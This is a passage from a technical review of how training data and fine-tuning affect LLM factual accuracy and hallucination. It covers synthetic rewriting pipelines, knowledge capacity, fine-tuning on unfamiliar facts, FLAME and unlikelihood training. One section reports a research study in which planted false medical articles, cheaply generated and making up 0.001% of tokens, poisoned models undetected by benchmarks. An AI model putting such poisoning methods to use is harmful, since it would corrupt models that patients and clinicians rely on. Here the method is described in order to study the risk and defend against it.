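The definitions widen the gap between encoded and known facts somewhat, since a fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two completion tests, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. The facts also come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favor in training. Still, the result changes how to read the older finding that models fail on facts with few supporting documents, because many of these failures in the largest models involve facts that the model has stored but can't retrieve. Calderon and colleagues conclude that future gains will come mainly from better use of stored knowledge, such as through reasoning. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments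 suggest that varied training text can also improve retrieval.

### Rewriting whole passages

The simplest pipelines prompt a language model to rewrite a passage. WRAP, from 2024, uses four prompts for different styles, including questions and answers. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC uses five, for formats such as lists of facts, question-answer pairs and Wikipedia-style prose.

The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) directly compares rewriting with repetition, using an early version of a trillion-parameter Chinese model. The Kimi team split long documents into pieces, had a model rewrite each piece in varied styles, joined the rewritten pieces and checked that the meaning matched the original. Ten passes over the original Wikipedia text gave 23.76% accuracy on SimpleQA. Ten passes over a single rewritten version gave 27.39%, and one pass over each of ten rewritten versions gave 28.94%.

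About 70% of the improvement therefore came from a single rewrite, even though that model also saw one wording ten times. It may have already seen the original articles earlier in pretraining, so that the rewrite served as a second wording, or rewritten prose may be easier to learn from. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The team rephrased each of its other large collections at most twice.

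The form of the new text also matters. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) compared paraphrases of 36 documents with explanatory versions, such as blog posts, questions and answers, and textbook chapters. For the same number of tokens, the explanatory versions taught more, even on tests of plain factual recall. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports that a 400-million-parameter model's world-knowledge score fell by 4.6% when text rewritten into structured formats was left out of its training data.

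### Active Reading

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, a Meta project, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) let the model choose the form of the training text. In the first stage, the model reads a document and proposes strategies for learning its contents, such as putting the events of a historical period on a timeline. In the second, the model applies each strategy to the document in a separate prompt, and the results become training text. In a more targeted version, the researchers tell the model to prepare for a trivia competition. It first writes questions covering everything in the document, then devises a way to memorize each kind of information.

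Lin and colleagues first tried this on the 3,449 SimpleQA questions that have a Wikipedia source. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on the matching articles, generating roughly 4 billion words with each method:

| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.4% |
| Original articles, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Questions and answers | 47.9% |
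| Active Reading, general | 63.3% |
| Active Reading, trivia version | 66.3% |

The original model scored 65.9% when given the right article, and Active Reading did about as well without it. But apart from a little general text, these models trained only on articles chosen because they contain the answers. Adding 4 or 16 times as many other Wikipedia articles lowered the scores substantially.

Lin and colleagues recovered the loss by raising the learning rate (the size of each training update) thirtyfold and mixing in much more ordinary pretraining text. Some models partway through this series of experiments gave fluent wrong answers. For example, one was asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. It had learned enough to state a plausible name, Geoffrey Hinton, as fact, but the article lists him as the winner in a different year.

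To train WikiExpert-8B, the full-scale version, Lin and colleagues turned 6 million Wikipedia articles into a trillion tokens. They added a trillion tokens of ordinary text and trained the model on the combined text four times, for 8 trillion tokens in all. Accuracy on all of SimpleQA rose from 7.2% to 23.5%, above the 17.1% of a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. Accuracy rose less on tests of better-known facts, from 29.0% to 31.2% on Natural Questions and from 64.3% to 68.5% on TriviaQA. Scores for other abilities fell, from 54.4 to 48.6 on grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and from 48.0 to 39.4 on a programming test (MBPP).

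Lin and colleagues checked the generated text for the answers to 100 questions. The question-and-answer text contained the most answers, but models learned less from it than from Active Reading's text. They think Active Reading worked better because its output was more varied, with less repeated phrasing between the texts made from one article.

### Starting from single facts

*AFCS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a different diagnosis. It describes Atomic-Fact-Conditioned Synthesis, a pipeline that Tencent's Hunyuan team published in October 2026. The pipeline is based on the premise that a model rewriting a passage leaves out many facts when it isn't told which ones to keep.

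AFCS first extracts atomic facts, using separate prompts for tables, lists, numbers and prose. From a table of prizewinners, for example, it extracts facts so that the winner, the year and the prize can each be the answer to a question. Every fact comes with the words in the article that support it. The model then checks each fact against the article and discards those without support. Finally, it uses the remaining facts to write summaries, paraphrases, continuations of a passage, and questions that have the facts as answers. From 6.7 million English Wikipedia articles, AFCS extracted 312.7 million facts and produced 142 million short texts.

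A separate model then judged what share of an article's facts survived, with their exact values, in the text made from it. The share was 85.1% for AFCS, 77.0% for Nemotron-CC and 73.0% for WRAP. Wang and colleagues read 200 facts that ordinary rewriting had missed and found three recurring kinds: people and organizations mentioned only in passing, entries in lists and tables, and exact dates reduced to a year. For instance, a rewrite might discuss an award without naming each year's winner.

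WRAP kept 72.9% of list and table entries, 73.4% of minor entities and 72.5% of precise dates, almost the same as its average for all facts, so their larger count doesn't show that ordinary rewriting drops them more often than other kinds of fact. The number of facts in an article made a much bigger difference. WRAP kept 82.2% of the facts in articles with fewer than 20, but only 61.2% in articles with 100 or more.

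The team then continued the pretraining of two base models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, on 20 billion tokens of each kind of text. SimpleQA Verified is a cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, PopQA covers both obscure and famous subjects, and HotpotQA's questions require combining facts. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Training text | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified | PopQA | HotpotQA |
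|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None added | 3.63 | 3.95 | 23.06 | 27.78 |
| 7B | Original articles | 3.90 | 4.90 | 25.23 | 28.26 |
| 7B | WRAP | 3.99 | 4.22 | 25.74 | 27.08 |
| 7B | Nemotron-CC | 3.99 | 4.16 | 26.42 | 27.40 |
| 7B | AFCS | 5.63 | 6.17 | 29.80 | 29.82 |
| 32B | None added | 5.94 | 5.78 | 29.17 | 34.50 |
| 32B | Original articles | 6.97 | 7.26 | 31.96 | 35.29 |
| 32B | WRAP | 7.10 | 7.20 | 32.46 | 35.07 |
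| 32B | Nemotron-CC | 6.82 | 7.24 | 33.01 | 34.60 |
| 32B | AFCS | 9.11 | 9.08 | 37.22 | 35.40 |

AFCS comes first in every column, although on HotpotQA the 32B model did almost as well with the original articles. Surprisingly, WRAP and Nemotron-CC clearly beat the original articles only on PopQA, by about a point at most. That seems to conflict with the Kimi K2 result, but the Kimi team's model was trained on the originals ten times, whereas 20 billion tokens is only a few passes over English Wikipedia. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that repeating Wikipedia text twice is only slightly worse than using new text, while heavier repetition is much worse. Rewriting probably helps only once further passes over the originals would add little.

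The gains were mainly on questions about obscure subjects. For PopQA subjects whose pages get 100 to 1,000 views a month, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 11.6% to 20.6%. For those with more than 10,000 views, it fell from 50.6% to 49.9%.

Wang and colleagues also varied how many facts they used and how often each appeared. A version with only questions and answers scored 27.0% on PopQA. The score fell to 25.7% with only one question per fact, and to 24.8% with half the facts but more questions about each. So the choice of facts matters here, although Lin and colleagues found that it explained little. The results probably differ because WikiExpert's training data had about 167,000 generated tokens per article, enough for nearly every fact to appear somewhere, while AFCS had about 2,900.

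AFCS text harmed other abilities less than Active Reading did. The team replaced 5 billion tokens of a 100-billion-token training mix with AFCS text and tested the 7B model on 12 general benchmarks. The average score rose from 68.2 to 69.3, although five scores fell, by up to 2.8 points.

### From accuracy gains to errors avoided

Lin and colleagues describe WikiExpert's gain on SimpleQA as an improvement of 222%, because accuracy more than tripled. The reduction in wrong answers is far smaller. If a model answers every question, its error rate is one minus its accuracy, and the share of errors avoided when accuracy rises from *a*₀ to *a*₁ is

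$$\frac{a_1-a_0}{1-a_0}$$

Applied to the main results, this gives:

| Comparison | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiExpert-8B and original model, SimpleQA | 7.2% → 23.5% | 92.8% → 76.5% | 18% |
| Kimi K2, ten rewrites instead of ten repeats, SimpleQA | 23.8% → 28.9% | 76.2% → 71.1% | 7% |
| AFCS 7B and original model, SimpleQA | 3.6% → 5.6% | 96.4% → 94.4% | 2% |
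| AFCS 32B and original model, SimpleQA | 5.9% → 9.1% | 94.1% → 90.9% | 3% |
| AFCS 7B and original model, PopQA | 23.1% → 29.8% | 76.9% → 70.2% | 9% |
| AFCS 32B and original model, PopQA | 29.2% → 37.2% | 70.8% → 62.8% | 11% |

The comparison favors WikiExpert, which trained on 400 times as many tokens as AFCS. Even so, WikiExpert would get more than three quarters of SimpleQA's questions wrong.

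All three studies reported only accuracy, so the wrong-answer figures are calculated by assuming that the models answered every question. In the AFCS experiments, the grading model did separate wrong answers from unattempted ones, but the published scores combine them. The assumption is reasonable for a base model prompted with solved examples, as in the AFCS tests, but much less safe for a finished chatbot. Suppose the original 8B model had abstained on 20% of the questions. It would have been wrong on 72.8%, and a WikiExpert that answered everything would have made more errors. If a model can abstain, whether extra coverage reduces hallucination depends on which questions it starts answering.

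### The cost in tokens

All of these methods need far more text than they start with. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared several of them on 265 stories in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, testing an 8B model with multiple-choice questions. They generated up to 700 million tokens, around 400 times the length of the stories. Gains leveled off with WRAP, Active Reading, question-and-answer text and EntiGraph, which writes about the relationships between the people and things in a document. The best of these methods remained 4.6% below retrieval, in which the model receives relevant passages when it answers.

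An equal mix of questions and Active Reading documents did better, reaching 67.0% accuracy, a relative gain of 2.6% over retrieval. Questions about unrelated medical records also made training on the story documents more effective. Han and colleagues take this to mean that questions partly teach a model how to recall facts, while documents supply the facts. When an 8B model wrote both kinds of text, their questions alone taught more per token than Active Reading, the opposite of Lin and colleagues' result. Han and colleagues suspect the difference comes from their answers, which include short explanations.

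Smaller models need more text. Han and colleagues estimate that a 14B model matches retrieval after training on text 102 times the length of the stories, while a 1.7B model needs 813 times. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), training for two passes over 455 million tokens of EntiGraph text, made from 1.3 million tokens of books, took about 41 hours on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips.

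The model that writes the text can be small. Lin and colleagues' 8B model scored 66.3% after training on text from an 8B generator and 62.3% after training on text from a 70B one. Han and colleagues found that a 70B generator hardly improved question-and-answer text, though it did improve documents. They got their best results by combining the extra training with retrieval. This combination beat retrieval with the original model by 9.1% on average.

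### How much a model can store

A model can store only a limited amount of information, however much text it is trained on. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in a later paper in the same *Physics of Language Models* series, measured this capacity in bits, where one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options. They trained models on up to 20 million invented biographies and calculated how much information the models must have stored to reproduce the facts as well as they did. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per parameter when it appeared 100 times.

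In their data a birth date has 67,200 possible values, which is about 16 bits. A model therefore needs around 8 parameters to store a date that appears 1,000 times in training, and around 16 to store one that appears 100 times. If each of the 312.7 million facts that AFCS took from Wikipedia also needed 16 bits, all of them would fit into about 2.5 billion parameters, at 8 parameters each. Many facts need more than 16 bits, and a model also has to store much else.

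Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7B model could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites one study that found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter, but it also cites another study's less optimistic estimate that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

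For the 7B and 8B models in these experiments, the number of times each fact appeared in training was probably a tighter limit than the models' capacity to store facts. AFCS generated about 60 tokens of text per extracted fact and trained on them roughly once, which is enough for a few mentions at most. WikiExpert trained on nearly 13,000 tokens per fact, by the same count of facts.

Worthless text also uses up a model's capacity to store facts. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, the capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special marker at the start of every useful passage reduced the loss to a factor of 2. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the site's name could serve as the marker on real web pages, since a model can learn for itself that text from wikipedia.org is rich in facts. Adding site names would take almost no compute compared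 with generating a trillion tokens.

### Missing facts and new mistakes

A faithful rewrite adds no facts to the original. Wang and colleagues searched their copy of Wikipedia for the answers to the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified. The source article was missing for 224 questions, and for another 221 the article was present but didn't contain the answer. A model that learned every article perfectly could therefore answer only 55.5% of the questions from them. Rewriting also can't supply facts about anything that happened after the articles were collected. Adding newer facts through training requires generating more text and training on it, while a retrieval system needs only the new article.

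When a model rewrites a document, it may fill gaps from its own memory and add claims the original lacked. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* warns that this also makes results harder to interpret, since a model trained on the rewrites may seem to have learned from the documents when it learned from the generator. If the generator's memory is wrong, the rewrites add a hallucination to the training data, possibly in several wordings, and varied repetition helps a model memorize false statements just as it does true ones. The *Kimi K2* report lists factual accuracy and hallucination among the unsolved problems of using such text more widely.

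When Wang and colleagues checked the facts extracted from 500 articles for AFCS, 94.1% were correct and supported by the source. At that rate, about 18 million of the 312.7 million extracted facts would be wrong or unsupported. The verification step should remove some of these, but the same model does the extracting and the verifying, so it may miss its own mistakes. Leaving out verification lowered SimpleQA accuracy only from 5.63% to 5.49%, well within the margin of error. This is only weak evidence that the mistakes are harmless, because a false date in the training text does harm when someone asks about that date, and few of the benchmark questions are likely to concern one of the mistaken facts.

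## Removing false and unfamiliar training examples

Ordinary benchmarks can also miss misinformation planted in the training text. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced small shares of The Pile, a public collection of training text, with false medical articles. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens made models more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they did as well on standard benchmarks as models trained on the original text. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* puts the increase in harmful completions at 4.8%.

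### False text

If nine in ten training documents that state a drug's dose give the correct one and the tenth gives a wrong one, a calibrated model will write the wrong dose about a tenth of the time. The error rate therefore depends on the share of false statements about that drug, which can be high even when false statements make up a tiny share of the whole dataset.

Alber and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 50,000 false articles about chosen medical terms, at an average of 600 tokens each and a total cost of under $100. Their larger models trained on about 105 billion tokens. In a run of that length, 0.001% is about a million tokens, or some 1,700 such articles. That is nothing next to the whole dataset, but it could outweigh everything else the model reads about an obscure drug. (The names of specific medications were among the rarest medical terms in The Pile.)

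Training data can be filtered by source. Alber and colleagues divided The Pile into parts whose content gets some outside check, such as the PubMed database of medical papers, and parts to which almost anyone can contribute, such as Common Crawl's copy of the open web. Dropping the unchecked parts would remove the easiest way for planted articles to enter the training data. It would also reduce medical coverage, because Common Crawl supplies a significant share of the medical mentions.

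Checking individual claims would discard less text, but Alber and colleagues applied such a check only to the models' output, not to the training text. Their program extracts medical relationships from each passage and looks them up in a database of 416,302 accepted ones. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, but judging by its published scores, about a fifth of what it flagged was harmless. The closest test on training text is AFCS, where skipping verification barely changed accuracy. That measure may miss the benefit of verification, since ordinary benchmarks also failed to detect the planted misinformation.

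Training examples can also be unfaithful to their source. Suppose a summarisation dataset pairs a news article with a summary that gives the mayor's age, which the article never mentions. The age may be right, but training on the pair rewards the model for adding details that the article doesn't support. Removing such pairs should make summaries more faithful. Thulke and colleagues (2025) tried this on a related task, answering questions from retrieved documents. Removing the unfaithful examples made the model's answers more faithful, according to *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026).

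### True answers that the model doesn't know

Fine-tuning on a true example can make a model hallucinate more if the model doesn't already know the fact. Suppose the example pairs a question about who founded a small company with the right name. If the model learned that name in pretraining, it can lower its loss by recalling it. Otherwise, it can still lower its loss somewhat by learning to answer such questions with a plausible name and no sign of doubt.

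Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this idea on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They first measured what the model already knew by asking each question with ten different prompts and collecting the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples for each prompt. They called a fact "highly known" if all ten of the most likely answers were right, "maybe known" if only some of them were, "weakly known" if only random samples were ever right, and "unknown" if all 170 answers were wrong.

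They then fine-tuned the model on equally large sets of questions and answers from each group. One version stopped when accuracy on separate questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, and the other continued for 50 passes. None of the test questions appeared in training:

| Facts in the fine-tuning data | Accuracy, stopped early | Accuracy after 50 passes | Accuracy on highly known facts after 50 passes |
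|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

After fine-tuning with 50 passes over unknown facts, the model failed on nearly half of the questions that it had reliably answered before. Examples that the model only sometimes got right were better training data than the most familiar ones, because they taught it to answer more questions of that kind. A filter strict enough to remove them would therefore leave the model failing on some questions whose answers it knows.

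Gekhman and colleagues also mixed known and unknown facts in different proportions and fitted a simple formula to the results:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx 36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here *N* is the number of training examples, and the other two counts cover only the examples the model has learned so far. When half the examples are unknown to the model, learning them should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. In the experiment, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. This model never abstained, so every correct answer it lost became an error.

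The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so stopping early prevented most of the damage, and deleting the unknown examples made hardly any further difference. With longer training, deleting them clearly helped. Relabelling them "I don't know" also helped. Gekhman and colleagues link these findings to Meta's decision to align the fine-tuning examples for its Llama 3 models with what the models had learned in pretraining.

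### What a model falls back on

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, looked at questions that the model can't answer. They proposed that fine-tuning teaches the model a "blind guess", meaning the one distribution of answers that gives the lowest total loss over all the unfamiliar examples when it ignores what each question asks:

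$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}}\mathcal{L}(P,s_i)$$

Here *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is the training signal for example *i*, such as the answer to imitate. The model should then fall back on this guess whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

An experiment on Llama 2 7B tested this with two training sets of multiple-choice questions. In the first set, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, half were B and half were C. The answers to familiar questions were spread evenly in both sets. As test questions became less familiar, the predictions of the model trained on the first set approached an even spread, and those of the model trained on the second approached half B and half C. Only the unfamiliar examples differed between the sets, so they must have caused the difference in predictions.

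Kang and colleagues found a similar result with trivia questions. A model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions declined to answer more often as questions became harder for it. When they instead assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers to random questions, the model declined equally often whether or not it knew the answer.

The same problem affects reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. Suppose a reward model is trained on GPT-3.5's answers, some of which contain true but unfamiliar claims that the reward model cannot verify. These claims have high scores, so the reward model learns to score unfamiliar claims highly. Kang and colleagues instead trained a reward model on scored answers from Llama 2 7B, the same model they built it from. Claims that were unfamiliar to Llama 2 7B were therefore also unfamiliar to the reward model, and most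 of them were wrong and had low scores.

With this "conservative" reward model, 64% of the facts in the final model's biographies were true, compared with 53% with the standard reward model and 47% after fine-tuning alone. For plots of books and films, the figures were 80%, 54% and 45%. The model's output contained at least as many true facts as it had after fine-tuning alone, so the gain came from leaving out false ones.

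### Why known facts get lost

Blind guessing explains a model's answers when it lacks a fact, but Gekhman and colleagues' model also lost facts it already had. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) examined this loss using a very small model (44 million parameters) and invented biographies like those of Allen-Zhu and Li. The model first learned general patterns, such as how common each birthplace was. It then made no visible progress for a while, and this period was longer when the data included more people. Finally, it began to learn which details belonged to which person.

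Hallucination appeared in that last phase, when the model started to learn about individuals. It made confident wrong predictions about people who were not in its training data, although it was less confident about them than about people who were.

Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on new people. Within a few hundred steps, it lost much of what it had learned about the original people while learning very little about the new ones. Mixing in biographies of the original people didn't stop this early drop, but it helped the model recover. The attention patterns, which the model uses to look up facts, hardly changed. The damage seemed to be in the feed-forward layers, which hold the associations between people and their details.

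*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of loss in newer but still small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts it had known before fine-tuning. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on these other facts peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as the model learned the new facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

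To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which countries some invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had codes such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million realistic names, accuracy on facts it already knew dropped by 39 points, but with codes it never dropped by more than 4. With 10,000 places, they also tried names that were partly code, and the drop grew steadily as the names became more realistic:

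| Invented names | Drop in accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|
| Codes | 2.1 points |
| Names with two code fragments | 3.8 points |
| Names with one code fragment | 7.2 points |
| Realistic names | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts overwrite old ones when the model represents the subjects of both similarly. They argue that if the model were just learning to answer questions without knowing the answers, new facts about subjects identified by codes should do as much harm as new facts about subjects identified by names.

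That argument isn't conclusive, because the model might learn to guess only about places with codes for names, which wouldn't affect its answers about Milan. But the researchers also found that learning realistic names shifted the model's internal representations of real places about twice as far as learning codes did, which fits their explanation better. Both their explanation and Kang and colleagues' could be right, because the researchers tested only facts that the model had known, while Kang and colleagues' explanation concerns facts that it never knew.

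Kaplan and colleagues also found that a model can learn new facts without losing many old ones. They trained the model for one pass on known facts and saved a copy. For the rest of training, they added a loss term that penalized the model when its output probabilities moved away from the copy's. This method, called self-distillation, cut the drop in accuracy on known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before. If new facts aren't wanted, updating only the attention layers also preserves known facts. A model trained this way learned to answer in the right format, kept 93% accuracy on known facts and learned only 1% of the new ones.

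The benefit was smaller on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. Standard fine-tuning lowered accuracy on known facts by 7.4 points from its peak, while self-distillation lowered it by 1.7 points. *PRISM* (2026) lists other options, including NOVA, which removes fine-tuning examples unfamiliar to the model.

### FLAME

If unfamiliar examples do harm, better-researched training answers could make a model less accurate. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, found this in a pilot study at Meta. (This is a different Lin from the one who led Active Reading.) They gave Llama 2 7B a search tool and had it write biographies of 500 people. These were more accurate than the ones it wrote unaided. The researchers then trained models on each kind and tested them, without the tool, on 183 other people:

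| Model | Factual precision | Correct claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Base model with search | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on its own biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuned on biographies written with search | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Preference training, own best over own worst | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| Preference training, search over own | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

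The two fine-tuned models differed little, but preference training had a much larger effect. When the search-based biographies were the preferred answer in each pair, the model made 34.9 wrong claims per biography and fewer correct claims than any other model in the table. This is probably because such pairs reward specific detail, which a model can imitate without having the facts.

The full method, FLAME, applies this lesson to general instructions. Lin and colleagues started with 3,200 prompts and human answers from Open Assistant, a crowdsourced dataset, and used a model to identify the prompts that required facts, such as a request for a history of coffee. They kept the human answers to the other prompts, such as a request for a story about a pig on the moon. For each prompt that required facts, they showed the base model five similar prompts with human answers, sampled ten answers from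 it, and trained on those answers instead.

In the preference stage, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, and FLAME ranked pairs of these answers by how well they followed the instruction. For factual prompts, it added pairs of the same answers, ranked by the share of their claims that retrieved documents supported. It dropped an added pair if the two answers differed too much in how well they followed the instruction.

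On Llama 2 70B, FLAME reached a factual precision of 47.9% on biographies, compared with 42.3% for the standard procedure. Wrong claims fell from 35.0 to 28.5 per biography, while correct claims rose slightly, from 24.6 to 25.9, so the gain didn't come simply from saying less. An automatic judge preferred FLAME's answers 51.2% of the time over the standard model's, so they were about equally helpful. FLAME undid only part of the harm from post-training, since the base model, prompted with examples, still had a higher precision (53.1%) and only 13.5 wrong claims per biography, although it also made far fewer correct ones.

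Most of the benefit on biographies came from the fine-tuning stage. When Lin and colleagues followed FLAME's fine-tuning with ordinary preference training, the model made 28.7 wrong claims, nearly as few as with the full method.

### Retests on newer models

Becker and colleagues retested FLAME's fine-tuning stage in August 2026 on Qwen 3 4B, again with Open Assistant prompts, and found no benefit. They point out that a base model's own answers contain errors, which training may reinforce. This problem may matter more for a 4-billion-parameter model than for Llama 2 70B, but they did not test that.

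They compared FLAME with three other ways of matching the training answers to what the model knows. One, UNIT<sub>cut</sub>, comes from an earlier study and deletes claims that the model gives a low probability. Another, Evidence Rewrite, starts from the model's own answers, as FLAME does, but keeps only claims that Wikipedia supports.

Recall Rewrite, the paper's main proposal, starts from the human answer. For each factual claim, GPT-5 mini writes five questions, and the base model answers each one twice. A claim passes if at least two of the questions get a correct answer and no more than two get a contradictory one. GPT-5 mini then rewrites the answer without the claims that failed, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left. About 79% of the factual claims passed.

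The results below come from biographies of 500 people. The counts of unsupported claims are calculated from the published totals and percentages:

| Fine-tuning answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 34.0% |
| UNIT<sub>cut</sub> | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% |
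| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 42.3% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% |

Recall Rewrite removed nearly four fifths of the unsupported claims but also half of the supported ones, and the model refused to write about half of the people. Becker and colleagues report an average score of 76.4% for it, but this counts every refusal as fully correct. Without the refusals, the average is about 52%. UNIT<sub>cut</sub> scores lower on the reported average, but it removed about a third of the unsupported claims and almost none of the supported ones.

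In a separate experiment, Becker and colleagues tested the cause more directly by training Qwen 3 4B on three versions of the same data, in which the model already knew all, half or none of the factual claims. Factual precision on biographies was 51.8% when all were known, 39.5% when half were and 39.1% when none were. All three versions included the same 302 refusals, but the model trained only on known claims refused 214 of the 500 biographies, compared with 13 when half the claims were known and 4 when none were. The unknown claims in the other training answers had apparently taught the model to answer instead of refusing. Cutting the share of unknown claims from 100% to 50% hardly helped, which suggests that a filter has to be fairly thorough to be useful, although these are single results from one small model.

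### Why adding facts can help in one place and hurt in another

Active Reading and AFCS train models on huge numbers of facts that the models don't know, and accuracy rises, but it fell when Gekhman and colleagues did something similar on a small scale. The usual explanation is that a model learns a fact in pretraining because it sees many mentions in varied wording, whereas in fine-tuning it sees a few mentions in one wording and learns only to sound as if it knew the fact. The experiments support parts of this explanation.

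Allen-Zhu and Li used biographies to show that wording affects whether a model can use a new fact. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) found a related problem in a model fine-tuned on a specialist subject. The model answered up to 80% of questions that resembled its training data but could retrieve nothing about new entities with uncommon names.

Varied wording doesn't protect the facts a model already has, though. Zucchet and colleagues assembled each biography afresh from a pool of different sentences, and fine-tuning on new people still erased old knowledge. Mixing in old material helped and, in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, so did penalizing changes in the model's output. The ordinary text in WikiExpert's training probably helped in the same way.

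Repeating the training examples more times isn't always safer. Gekhman and colleagues' model did worst after 50 passes through the data, when it had learned all the unknown examples. But Zucchet and colleagues' model lost old facts early and learned new ones later, so a short round of fine-tuning could make a model forget old facts without learning the new ones.

The role of the training stage itself is still conjecture. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning normally use the same loss, so the difference must come from the amount of data, its format, the other training data or the state of the model when it is trained on the new facts. None of these experiments tested this by training a model on the same new facts at both stages, with the same wording and number of repetitions, and then counting its errors on other facts.

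A developer can avoid much of the conflict by teaching the model the relevant facts before supervised fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues (2025), cited by Becker and colleagues, do this through continued pretraining. If the model learns the facts at that stage, the fine-tuning answers that use them are no longer unfamiliar.

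## Penalising contradiction

The next-word loss scores each training passage separately, so it can't penalise a contradiction between two answers. Suppose a model tells one user that a bridge opened in 1932 and another that it opened in 1937. Each reply looks plausible by itself, but at least one is false. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many persistent failures arise because developers specify how a model should respond to one input at a time and never compare its responses to different inputs.

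Developers can instead add a term to the loss or the reward that penalises contradiction. Depending on the method, it penalises answers that contradict what the model said earlier in a conversation, a document it is summarising, or its answers to other questions.

### Earlier words in a conversation

A chatbot that has said it dislikes running may later say that it loves to run. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, used contradicting replies as examples of what not to say. Their unlikelihood loss reverses the usual one. For a contradicting reply *y* to a conversation *x*, it is

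$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}=-\sum_t \log\big(1-p(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\big)$$

The penalty covers every word of the contradicting reply, including words that don't cause the contradiction. A word adds about 2.3 to the penalty if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, about 0.1 if the probability is 0.1, and nothing if it is 0. Li and colleagues multiplied the penalty by a chosen weight and added it to the next-word loss on acceptable replies.

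The examples came from Persona-Chat, a dataset of conversations between people playing invented characters. A second dataset, Dialogue NLI, pairs sentences from these conversations and labels each pair as entailment (the second sentence follows from the first), contradiction or neutral. Li and colleagues used about 110,000 contradicting pairs for the penalty and about 310,000 other pairs for ordinary training.

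Li and colleagues measured the perplexity of each kind of reply, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step. Before unlikelihood training, contradicting replies had a perplexity of 12.5 and neutral ones 36.7, so the model rated contradictions as more probable. The researchers think this is partly because a contradicting reply repeats many words from the original statement. Unlikelihood training raised the perplexity of contradicting replies to 248.9 and that of neutral ones only to 39.4. Given one reply of each kind, the model favored the neutral one 78% of the time, up from 18%.

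The model's preferences depended on what the speaker had already said, so it had not simply learned to avoid certain sentences. After the speaker said they didn't like running, it strongly favored "I despise running" over "I love running". When they had said they did like running, the preference reversed. The original model favored "I love running" in both cases.

The effect was smaller in whole conversations, where the model favored the neutral reply 69.8% of the time, up from 36.8%. These tests compare the probabilities of ready-made replies, so they don't show how often the model contradicts itself in conversations it writes. They also measure only consistency, because there is no fact about whether an invented character likes running.

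### A source document

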